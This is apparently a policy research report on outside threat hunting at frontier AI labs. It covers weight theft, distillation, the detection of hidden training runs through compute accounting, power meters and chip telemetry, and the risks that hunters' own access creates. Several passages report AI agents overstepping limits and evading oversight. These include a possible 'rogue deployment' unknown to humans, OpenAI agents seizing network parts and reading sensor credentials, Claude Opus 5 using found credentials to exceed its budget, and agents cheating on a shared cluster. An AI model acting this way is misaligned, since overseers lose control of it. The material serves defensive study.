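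Classified indicators probably help least against the most dangerous attackers. RAND distinguishes between the standard operations of leading states, each of which can run more than 100 a year, and a handful of top-priority ones. An agency that runs a hundred operations has good reason to reuse servers and tools, which gives other governments a chance to recognise them. For a top-priority operation, a dedicated team can develop methods for a single target. Thiergart and colleagues plan for the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. If such a team reuses nothing from earlier operations, classified indicators will not match its activity.

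The government could get some of the same benefit by giving secret indicators to lab employees with security clearances. These employees know what normal activity looks like on their network, so they might search it better than an outsider. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to rank priorities for AI security, and the experts ranked information sharing second for importance. Outside hunting did not make the top ten for either importance or cost-effectiveness. That is only weak evidence against it, since the experts ranked broad areas of work and may never have considered it.

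A government team would still have an advantage when an indicator is too sensitive to share with a lab, or when finding the attacker requires comparing raw logs that competing labs won't show each other. It could also bring experience of how state hackers behave once inside a network, which a list of indicators can't convey.

### What a hunter would not see

An outside hunter will probably miss a wiretap on a cable, or equipment outside the building that picks up stray signals from the computers, because neither is likely to leave a record at the lab. A cloud company or a customer may also have copies of the weights on networks that the agreement with the lab doesn't cover. RAND also notes that a model's architecture, the design of the network before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the lab.

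The largest gap is distillation, in which a rival signs up as a customer, asks the lab's model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival never breaks into the lab's network or touches the weights. It doesn't get an exact copy and still needs its own chips and engineers, but it can gain some of the model's abilities for much less than the lab spent developing them.

In a joint warning about distillation in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a lab blocked one.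 The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

The warning lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The general accusation has more support. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation earlier in the year. As the alleged victims, they had an interest in the government's response, but they also had the customer records.

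Those records contain the evidence of distillation. The agencies advise labs to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. EDR data from the lab's own machines would show none of this. A cap on outgoing data wouldn't help much either, because a billion tokens take up only about 4 gigabytes, and they leave as ordinary answers to customers.

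A government team could help by comparing accounts across labs, since the distillers deliberately spread their requests over many providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share information for this purpose, and Security Management reported that the White House planned to tell labs about foreign attempts it knew of. Neither step requires the government to hunt inside a lab. Hunters who searched customer records themselves would read the questions of many people who had done nothing wrong.

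### The record of known thefts

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts prepares for governments, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked beyond recovery, involving Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024. In both, the developer had given the weights to people outside the company and one of them passed on a copy, so a hunter on the developer's network would probably have seen no sign of either leak.

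None of the incidents reported in 2026 was a confirmed theft of weights. In April, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic could cut off their access to the model, which would not have been enough if they had a copy of the weights. In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In a separate case, Linwei Ding took designs from Google rather than weights.

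In an older case, from 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Together, these incidents suggest that code, designs and access to models have been easier to take than weights, which are much larger and usually more tightly controlled.

A lack of public reports of theft doesn't show that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about had never become public. A government that stole a model could run it in secret for years, and the lab might not notice, because it would still have its own copy.

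### Hardware that protects the weights

Hunting can reveal a thief, but good enough hardware could make the stolen file useless. A lab can easily encrypt weights in storage, but they normally have to be decrypted to run the model, and anyone who controls the server may then be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the AI chip, which decrypts them only inside a protected area that the rest of the server can't read. Before the weights arrive, the chip proves cryptographically that it is genuine and is running approved software.

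With confidential computing in place, an intruder who took over the server would get only encrypted data. The protection would work at any hour, against insiders as well as outsiders, without anyone having to read an alert. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many of the stronger measures but overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step.

Chips on sale now only partly protect model weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to keep their memory private. Manufacturers also don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also combine approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks the weights. Fixing these problems may require new chip designs, which take years.

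The draft standard would also keep the most capable models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building, run only approved code and have a hardware cap on outgoing data. Anything too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives. That could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Gekker and colleagues propose a tamper-resistant module for storing weights, which their experts ranked eighth for importance.

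None of this protects against distillation, or against misuse by somebody who has permission to use the model. Hardware can also have flaws, and a hunter could look for attempts to exploit them. The chips' records of what software they ran would be valuable for this, because they should be hard for an intruder on the server to fake. At labs that enforce the cap on outgoing data through network settings, a hunter could also check whether anyone had raised it.

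The draft SL5 standard, one of the strictest designs, forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world, which rules out a remote link like CISA's Persistent Access. A thief could also use such a link to send the weights out. Outside hunters would have to work inside the building, or receive logs through equipment that lets data travel in only one direction.

The SL5 task force wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, but Gekker and colleagues expect it to take until at least 2031. Labs can lower their caps on outgoing data and cut the number of people with access to the weights much sooner, and those steps would probably reduce the risk of theft more than an outside hunter. Hunters could also start on labs' current networks, where they would be most likely to catch a state attacker who reuses known tools and spends weeks looking for the weights.

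## What an outside hunter could see of an unsanctioned training run

An unsanctioned training run can take place entirely inside the lab, whereas a thief who copies model weights has to move a very large file out. The run can use machines that train models every day, so most of its traces look like normal work. A hunter who spots a suspicious run still has to find out whether anyone permitted it.

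### Who starts the run

An outsider with a stolen account might use the lab's chips to train a model or alter one of the lab's own. An employee might start a run that managers had refused, and an AI agent with permission to submit training jobs could do the same. The lab's management might also order a run that a law or an agreement forbids.

If an outsider, an employee or an agent starts the run, the lab wants the hunter to find it and has good reason to hand over accurate records. If management starts it, the people hiding the run also control the records. The hunter's job then becomes verification, checking the claims of people who may be lying. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a customer who rents chips and the company that operates them. The operator can trust its own measurements of a customer's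 activity because the customer controls only its own programs. But the operator could give an inspector false readings, since it controls all the software on the machines.

AI agents may already be capable of something close to an unsanctioned training run. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment found that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any human knowing, and might have had a motive to do so. A rogue deployment runs a model instead of training one, but it also needs chips that nobody has approved for that use. In July, agents at OpenAI took over parts of the company's research network, which is the sort of access agents would need to start a rogue deployment.

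*RSIGym* (2026) reports a small case of unapproved computing in its test environment, where agents try to improve AI systems. A second AI agent followed each run, reading the first agent's actions, training jobs and spending. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found credentials for its own model and used them to send requests to about 14 models outside its budget. The researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about six cents. The requests did not reduce the agent's budget, so spending records alone would probably not have shown them.

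An insider or agent can also tamper with a run the lab has approved. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that either could poison the training data or corrupt the training code, and so affect later generations of models. This tampering needs no extra chips, so a hunter who only measured chip use would miss it. To catch it, the lab would have to review changes to its code and data.

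### What a run leaves behind

Training adjusts a model's weights over and over. A large run spreads the work across thousands of chips, which exchange results after each step. The table lists the main evidence such a run leaves.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where a hunter would look |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedule | Who asked for chips, how many and for how long | The program that shares out the cluster's chips |
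| Chip use | How busy and hot the chips were, and how much memory they used | Counters built into the chips |
| Power | How much electricity a server or building drew, and in what pattern | Power meters, if they take readings often enough |
| Traffic between machines | Which chips were working together | Network equipment inside the cluster, which may keep only totals |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the half-trained model, saved so that the run can resume after a fault | Storage systems |

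On a server with EDR, a hunter can see who logged in, which program started and perhaps which files it wrote. EDR doesn't normally measure what the AI chips are doing or the total time they spend on each job. A lab probably collects much of that data to allocate chips and find faults, but the engineers who run the cluster may keep it separate from the security team's records.

When the lab wants the run found, a hunter can learn most by comparing these records. The hunter could search for chips that are busy while the schedule lists them as free, or for jobs that are labelled as tests of a finished model but use their chips as training would.

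Rahman and Tajdari built software that could help with the mislabelled jobs. It detects training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs it was right about 98% of the time, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training jobs. On the hardest types of disguised job, which were new to it, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The largest tests used eight chips. At a lab that runs 10,000 non-training jobs a day, the software would raise about 300 false alarms, so the hunter would need the schedule and the staff's explanations to narrow them down.

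The schedule has its own weakness, because an approved job can turn into something else after it starts. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment where AI agents shared a cluster. The scheduling program, Slurm, prevented agents from touching each other's jobs, but an agent could still change what its own jobs did. The experimenters detected cheating by examining the agents' commands, jobs and messages.

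### How large a run could stay hidden

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100. A run of 10²⁶ operations then needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Dividing that by the number of chips gives the length of the run in seconds.

| Size of run | On 1,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
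|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 7.9 years | 29 days |

For comparison, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴.

At a lab with 100,000 chips, an unsanctioned training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 8% of the chips for a year. Colleagues waiting for those chips would probably ask where they had gone. A run of 10²⁴ operations over the same period would need only 0.08%, or about 80 chips, which could easily pass as spare capacity.

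A run of any fixed size also becomes easier to hide as labs buy more chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) projected that the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of chips like the H100. Ten million such chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about seven hours.

Further training of an existing model is much harder to notice. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Training a model with a trillion weights on a billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or four hours on 1,000 chips. A small run can still be harmful, because further training can remove a model's safety measures.

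To rule out hidden runs, a lab would need compute accounting. It would keep a register of everything its chips did, let somebody check it, and show that too little chip time was left for a forbidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a way to prove that no run above a certain size took place.

The lab with 100,000 chips has about 2.6 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds in a 30-day month, enough for one run of 10²⁶ operations. If it can account for 95% of that time, the remaining 5% is enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is too few for a 10²⁶ run that month but enough for five runs of 10²⁴. To rule out even one of those, the lab would have to account for more than 99% of its chip time. If 5% went unaccounted for every month, the total would be enough for a 10²⁶ run after about 19 months.

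### Checking a lab's own account

When management may be lying, an inspector has to check that the declared work is what the lab says it is and that there is no undeclared work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that undeclared work could take place in a data centre the inspector doesn't know about. A hunter on the lab's own network would not see that work.

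An inspector can check declared work by repeating some of it. The lab keeps sealed records of a run, and the inspector picks some steps, reruns them and compares the results. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a working version for further training of models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Rerunning the work reproduced all 2,100 steps exactly, and the changes that made this possible added roughly 10% to the training time. That is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger and train on thousands of chips. *OVIG* (2026) describes another auditing method, which allows small numerical differences on the grounds that exact repetition is difficult in systems tuned for speed.

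The inspector would not need to repeat everything, because the chance of finding a false record grows with each random check, as it does with each hunt. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of including a false record when one in a thousand is false. But a run that the lab never recorded can't appear in the sample, so the inspector also needs an independent measure of how much computing the chips did.

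Repeating the work also requires computers that both sides trust, because the records may contain the lab's most valuable code and data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) called this "a tall order". They judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them.

### Inspections and power meters

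Inspections of data centres need the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. This would show how much computing power the lab has, but not how the lab uses it. Belfield suggests starting with regular usage reports from the largest data centres and adding inspections later. Inspectors could also send puzzles to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that responds too slowly may be running undeclared work. In the extreme case, inspectors could confirm that the chips are switched off, but the lab would lose all income from running its existing models.

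A power meter gives the inspector a measurement that the lab's software can't falsify. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They could tell training apart from running a finished model and from work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy, using five seconds of readings. They tested only one chip, and the method would probably need inspectors on site all the time.

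A single meter for a whole data centre would be more practical. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method to track that rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it still detected 87% of runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

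The method still needs a test in a real data centre. Even if it works there, it would detect only that training is probably under way, not which run it is or how large. Frontier labs train models all the time, so a meter would be most useful at a site that a lab says it uses only to run finished models.

Measuring the amount of hidden work is harder. The energy a chip uses per operation varies widely, and the lab controls many of the factors that affect it, so the same power reading fits many different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's stated capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Further restrictions, including repeating the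 declared work under the observed conditions, reduced the figure to 5.9%. If that held for 100,000 chips, at least six hidden runs of 10²⁴ operations each could still take place every month.

### Taps and devices on chips

A network tap copies or measures the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would record a fingerprint of all the data, and an inspector could later demand the original data for any fingerprint and check it in a secure facility. Nobody has built this system yet, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The taps would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the data centre, but they would not directly detect the run, and a lab could still use the resulting model inside.

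Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the traffic between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast connections inside it and a slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry a finished model's answers but would be too slow for efficient training across many groups. They expect this to require only minor changes to existing technology, and physical access to check that nobody adds a cable.

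Devices on or beside the chips could give the most detailed evidence. Under a proposal called FlexHEG, a secure processor would observe an AI chip's work, save samples of its memory and resist tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that one version could probably be ready for existing chips in under two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the wider framework as at an early design stage. Existing chips have some of the necessary security features, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements that don't require trusting the chip's own software, but these give only statistical signs that a chip is busy.

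Until such devices exist, people may be the best source of evidence about a run that management has ordered. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal those people are. As labs hand more of their research to AI agents, fewer people may be able to report such a run.

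### Telling permitted training from forbidden training

A hunter who finds a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations cannot tell from the power readings or chip data whether anybody approved it. To find out, the hunter needs a register of approved runs and a rule that defines which runs need approval.

A lab could create both itself to guard against outsiders, employees and agents. The register could list each run's purpose, approver and maximum chip time, and a hunter could then look for jobs that lack an entry or exceed their limit. Requiring approval for every experiment would slow research badly, so small jobs might draw on a team's general allowance. The lab would have to keep those allowances low, because a large one could be enough to train an existing model further.

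Somebody outside the lab has to set the rule and keep the register to guard against the lab's own management. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but did not require them to ask permission. Belfield proposes that such reports could develop into a system in which regulators assess a frontier run's risks and approve it before it starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests allowing only authorised operators to run the largest clusters.

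*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest detailed proposal. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, so even a small secret run would be slow. The approval system would give inspectors the register they need, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

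The US government had not published its newer framework for AI models by mid-October 2026, so the public could not tell which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Later that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such disclosures could help reveal how much training is already done by AI agents.

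A threshold based on the number of operations also goes out of date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ at the slow end and 3 × 10²² at the fast end. Advances in training across many small sites could also let a developer avoid the monitored facilities. And a lab can make a finished model more capable by letting it work for longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not cover. Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold, but they would then have to approve many more ordinary experiments, and hunters would have to account for almost every hour of chip time.

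## The new risks that outside access creates

Outside hunters need software on the lab's machines, accounts to run it, and somewhere to store what they collect. Anyone who takes over one of these gains much of the hunters' access. Before a lab lets hunters in, it has to weigh the thefts they might prevent against the break-ins and accidents their access might cause.

### What a hunter's tools can do

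The powers that make EDR software useful to a hunter would also be useful to a thief.

| Power | How a hunter uses it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Download files | Examine a suspicious program | Copy code, research notes or weights |
| Copy a machine's memory | Find malware that leaves no file behind | Read passwords, keys and decrypted data |
| Search stored logs | Trace an intruder's path | Find passwords that a program logged by accident, and learn which machines hold the weights |
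| Run commands | Remove malware | Install malware or delete data |
| Cut a machine off from the network | Contain an intruder | Interrupt training |
| Push updates | Add new detection rules everywhere | Reach every machine at once |

Microsoft's manual for "live response", the part of its EDR software that connects an analyst to a remote machine, describes most of these powers. VMware's manual for a similar product describes another, a command that copies everything in a machine's memory.

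Microsoft's customers can give each analyst a basic or an advanced role. The basic role can't run scripts or put files on a machine, but it can download files of up to 3 GB each. A lab's most valuable property is its files, so this access is riskier there than in a factory, where it may be fairly harmless. A thief with the basic role could take a lab's code and research notes, although the size limit would make it harder to copy a terabyte of weights.

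Many EDR products also run partly in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything else on the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that software there can observe every program that starts and every file that changes, and can block malware before it does damage.

The US government described the dangers of such access when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling security software in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) explains how Russia could use the software to read customers' files, install malware or withhold updates from chosen customers. The argument was based on what Russia could make Kaspersky do, regardless of how well the products found malware.

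Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately collect sensitive data on Americans and offered safeguards. The US Bureau of Industry and Security rejected them, partly because the company's leaders could change its internal rules at any time. A lab could raise the same objection to an outside threat hunter, even one from the government, because a later administration might misuse the access. Limits on the hunter are more convincing if the lab's own equipment enforces them.

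### When trusted access failed

The US Treasury used a service from BeyondTrust to give its staff remote technical help. In December 2024, BeyondTrust told the Treasury that somebody had stolen a key that protected the service. The Treasury Department (2024) told Congress that the thief had used the key to access some employees' workstations and unclassified documents. It attributed the attack to hackers backed by the Chinese government.

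BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity on 2 December and confirmed it on 5 December, CyberScoop reported, but the Treasury heard about it only on 8 December. A standing link like CISA's Persistent Access Capability could fail in the same way. An attacker who obtained the hunters' key could steal a lab's files however well the lab protected its own network, and the lab might depend on the hunters to tell it about the theft.

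CISA has also been hacked. On 19 January 2024 it ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in remote-access products made by Ivanti. Within a week, it learned that hackers had used Ivanti flaws to get into two of its own systems. Letters released by Senator Grassley (2025) show that CISA learned this from a security researcher and one of its suppliers.

One of the two systems held security plans and vulnerability assessments from chemical plants, along with personal details of 506,191 people whom the government had checked for links to terrorism. CISA had stopped collecting this information in July 2023 but still had it six months later.

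In April 2024, DHS told Congress that it had no evidence of theft. But the system was old and recorded little, so CISA could not "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". CISA wrote to the plants in June, five months after the break-in (CISA, 2024). It repeated that it had found no evidence of theft and warned that hackers might have seen the data, but did not mention the gap in its records. CISA had encrypted the data, which probably limited the harm.

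Hunters at several AI labs would build a similar collection, with notes on each lab's weaknesses and on the machines they couldn't search. They could reduce the danger by deleting what they no longer needed, but they would lose the kind of old logs that exposed Linwei Ding's uploads at Google. Each lab could keep those logs itself.

A hunter's list of suspects is valuable too. In February 2026 the FBI discovered that hackers had broken into a system that stores data about whom its surveillance targets call. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), the hackers got in through a third party and probably obtained the targets' phone numbers. A foreign spy service could use the numbers to work out which of its agents the FBI had noticed. Similarly, an intruder or disloyal employee at a lab could use the hunters' open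 cases to find out who was under suspicion.

The closest parallel to government access inside a private company is the wiretap system that telephone companies run to carry out court orders. In 2024 the Salt Typhoon hackers reached some of these systems, and the FBI and CISA found that the hackers had copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. The hackers also stole customers' call records and listened in on people in politics and government. The agencies didn't say in their statement that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. The case is therefore weaker evidence that such systems cause break-ins than that they attract spies and add to the damage.

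The most widespread failure came from a faulty update, not an attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its customers' Windows machines. The rules required the software to check 21 pieces of information about an event, but it had only 20. It tried to read the missing one from a part of memory it should not have read, and because it was running in the kernel, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mistake because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st piece.

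Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. These included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. The outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, according to Channel Dive. It took ten days to get about 99% of the affected software running again. At a lab, a similar mistake could stop training on thousands of machines.

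CrowdStrike sent the rules as data, not as a new version of the program, so a lab that reviewed only new versions would not have checked them. Hunters depend on such quick updates to search everywhere for a new indicator the same day they learn of it.

Attackers can also get in through software updates. In March 2026, hackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, and the European Commission installed the compromised version as a routine update. CERT-EU (2026), the security team for EU institutions, found that the hackers obtained a key to the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March. The first alerts came five days later. The hackers took about 92 GB of compressed data, more than the 63 GB that a one-terabyte model would occupy after the sixteenfold compression in the earlier example.

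The Commission was one of many victims. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, cites Mandiant's count of more than 1,000 affected cloud environments and names the AI contractor Mercor as the first victim to confirm a breach. In November 2026, hackers took over the update system of cPGuard, a security program for web servers. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports that they used it to install a backdoor and collect password hashes.

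An attacker can do great damage with an administrator's ordinary tools, even without a malicious update. In March 2026 an attack stopped the medical technology company Stryker from manufacturing, shipping and processing orders, according to TechNadu's *CISA Urges Organizations to Harden Endpoint Management Systems After Cyberattack* (2026). Stryker saw no sign of malware. A week later, CISA (2026) urged organisations to protect the software they use to manage their computers, because attackers were misusing it.

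The attacker might also be one of the lab's own AI agents, like those at OpenAI that read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI has not reported that the agents used these credentials, but an agent that could switch off the sensors or feed them false data would be much harder to catch.

### When hunting still lowers the total risk

Suppose a lab has a chance *p* of losing its weights in any one year. Hunting prevents a fraction *d* of those thefts, but the hunters' access adds a new chance *q* of theft. The lab's yearly risk changes from *p* to about *p*(1 − *d*) + *q*, so the lab gains only if *q* is less than *p* × *d*. If *p* is 10% and *d* is 30%, hunting prevents three percentage points of risk, and *q* has to stay below three points. (The exact limit is about 3.2 points, because in some years both kinds of theft would happen and the sum counts them twice.)

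The table shows the highest acceptable *q*, in percentage points, for other values.

| Yearly theft risk without hunters | Hunting prevents 10% of thefts | Hunting prevents 30% | Hunting prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 30% | 3 | 9 | 15 |

These numbers are all invented, and nobody has good estimates to replace them. The cases above are no basis for estimating *q*, because they are failures that became public, and there is no count of similar services that ran for years without one. The value of *d* is just as uncertain, because it should include only thefts the lab's own staff would have missed.

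The table shows that a lab with better security can tolerate less risk from its hunters. If hunters prevent 30% of thefts but their access adds one percentage point of risk, a lab that starts with a 10% risk of theft ends up at 8%, while one that starts at 2% ends up at 2.4%. Labs should therefore tighten limits on outside access as their defences improve. The draft SL5 standard is consistent with this, since it forbids remote links to the most protected network.

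The total can also hide a shift in who is likely to steal the weights. Suppose that six of the ten points of risk come from criminals and routine state operations, and four from a top-priority operation by a leading state. Hunters who recognise known tools might remove 2.7 points of the first kind of risk but only 0.3 of the second. If their access adds two points, and only a leading state can exploit it, the total falls from ten to nine, but the risk from the leading state rises from four to 5.7. A lab that fears that state far more than it fears criminals would be worse off.

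The formula counts only thefts of weights. It leaves out crashes and leaked security plans, which are other risks of letting hunters in. It also leaves out the benefits of discovering a theft even when it is too late to stop it.

### One platform for every lab

A hunter that watches several labs can compare them, but it also gives an attacker a way into all of them. Several recent failures spread from one key, password or update to many organisations or machines.

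The BeyondTrust breach involved 17 customers, according to *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (WA SOC, 2025), a notice from the Western Australian government's security team. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the cPGuard update went to nearly 3,000 servers. In October 2026, attackers used one stolen credential from ConnectWise's backup service to sign in to 173 customers' Microsoft 365 systems, according to *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In* (The Hacker News, 2026). The stolen key at the European Commission gave access to data from the websites of as many as 71 clients, at least 29 of them other EU bodies.

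Suppose five labs each have a 10% yearly chance of losing their weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five lose them in the same year is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 0.001%. Now suppose all five join one threat-hunting platform, which prevents 30% of thefts at each lab but has a 1% yearly chance of a compromise that exposes every lab's weights.

| Yearly chance | No outside hunters | One shared platform |
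|---|---|---|
| A particular lab loses its weights | 10% | 8% |
| At least one lab does | 41% | 31% |
| All five do | 0.001% | 1% |

Each lab is safer, and a theft somewhere is less likely, but losing all five models in one year is a thousand times as likely as before. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose five models than one. A thief who wants only the best available model gains little from the other four. A government trying to preserve its country's lead in AI might consider losing all five much worse, because a rival with all of them would have caught up with every lab.

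The thousandfold increase is probably an overestimate because real labs aren't independent. They buy chips from the same manufacturers, rent computers from the same cloud companies and may already use the same EDR product. If a shared supplier already creates a 0.5% chance of losing all five models, the hunting platform raises it to about 1.5%, a threefold increase.

Five separate platforms, each with the same 1% risk, would keep each lab's risk at about 8% without making a joint loss more likely. They would need different software, keys and administrators, since five copies of one product could all fail from the same flaw. The hunters could no longer search all the labs' records together, and that ability is one of the strongest reasons for having a government hunter. They could still exchange short lists of suspicious addresses, which would reveal a server that appears at three labs but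 not a pattern visible only in the raw logs.

### Ways to limit the access

Most restrictions on hunters reduce both the risk the hunters add and the number of thieves they catch. A restriction is worthwhile if it cuts the added risk (*q*) by more than the lab's yearly risk of theft (*p*) times the drop in the share of thefts prevented (*d*). For example, if *p* is 10% and a restriction lowers *d* from 30% to 20%, the risk of theft rises by one percentage point, so the restriction must cut *q* by more than one point.

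Read-only sensors can record activity but can't run commands, change files or isolate machines. If the sensors work from a copy of the network traffic, as CyberSentry's do, a faulty update can't crash the lab's computers either. But the hunters can't inspect a machine's memory or evict an intruder themselves, and encrypted traffic hides a lot from them. The lab's staff would have to act on the hunters' warnings, which does little harm if somebody is always on call but a lot if the response takes hours, as it did at OpenAI. A read-only sensor must also be unable to download arbitrary files, or it creates the same problem as Microsoft's basic role.

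Where hunters do need software on each machine, running it outside the kernel would be safer. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a trial of a system that would let security companies build products that run there. If such a product crashed, Windows could usually keep running. But software outside the kernel detects a new program only after the program has started, which may be too late to stop a fast one. Malware can also interfere with it more easily. Channel Dive reports that the change could take years. It also applies only to Windows, so it would not help on a lab's Linux servers.

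If logs leave the lab through a one-way link, an attacker who took over the hunters' platform would get the logs but could not use the link to reach the lab. The hunters would be limited to what the lab already records, because they couldn't query its machines for more detail. The link would also need a daily limit on data, because a thief inside the lab might hide the model's weights among the logs. At 10 GB a day, sending out a one-terabyte model would take 100 days, and a version compressed to about 60 GB would take about six.

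The lab could instead keep the logs and let the hunters run their queries on its premises, so that only the results leave. A breach of the hunters' platform would then expose some results and open cases rather than months of records. But the lab's staff might see the queries, and a disloyal employee could warn an intruder. Intelligence agencies would probably be reluctant to put their most secret indicators into such a system. If the lab's managers were the suspects, they could also alter the records before a query ran.

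After the Stryker attack, CISA recommended that a second administrator approve high-impact actions, such as wiping a device. At a lab, one approver could work for the hunter and the other for the lab. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of taking over each approver's account in a year, the chance of taking over both is 0.01%. The risks would not be independent if both accounts used the same login system, and a poisoned update might bypass the approval. Waiting for approval would slow the hunters down, so the lab might require it for commands and file downloads but not for ordinary log searches, so that those searches detect as much as they would without the rule.

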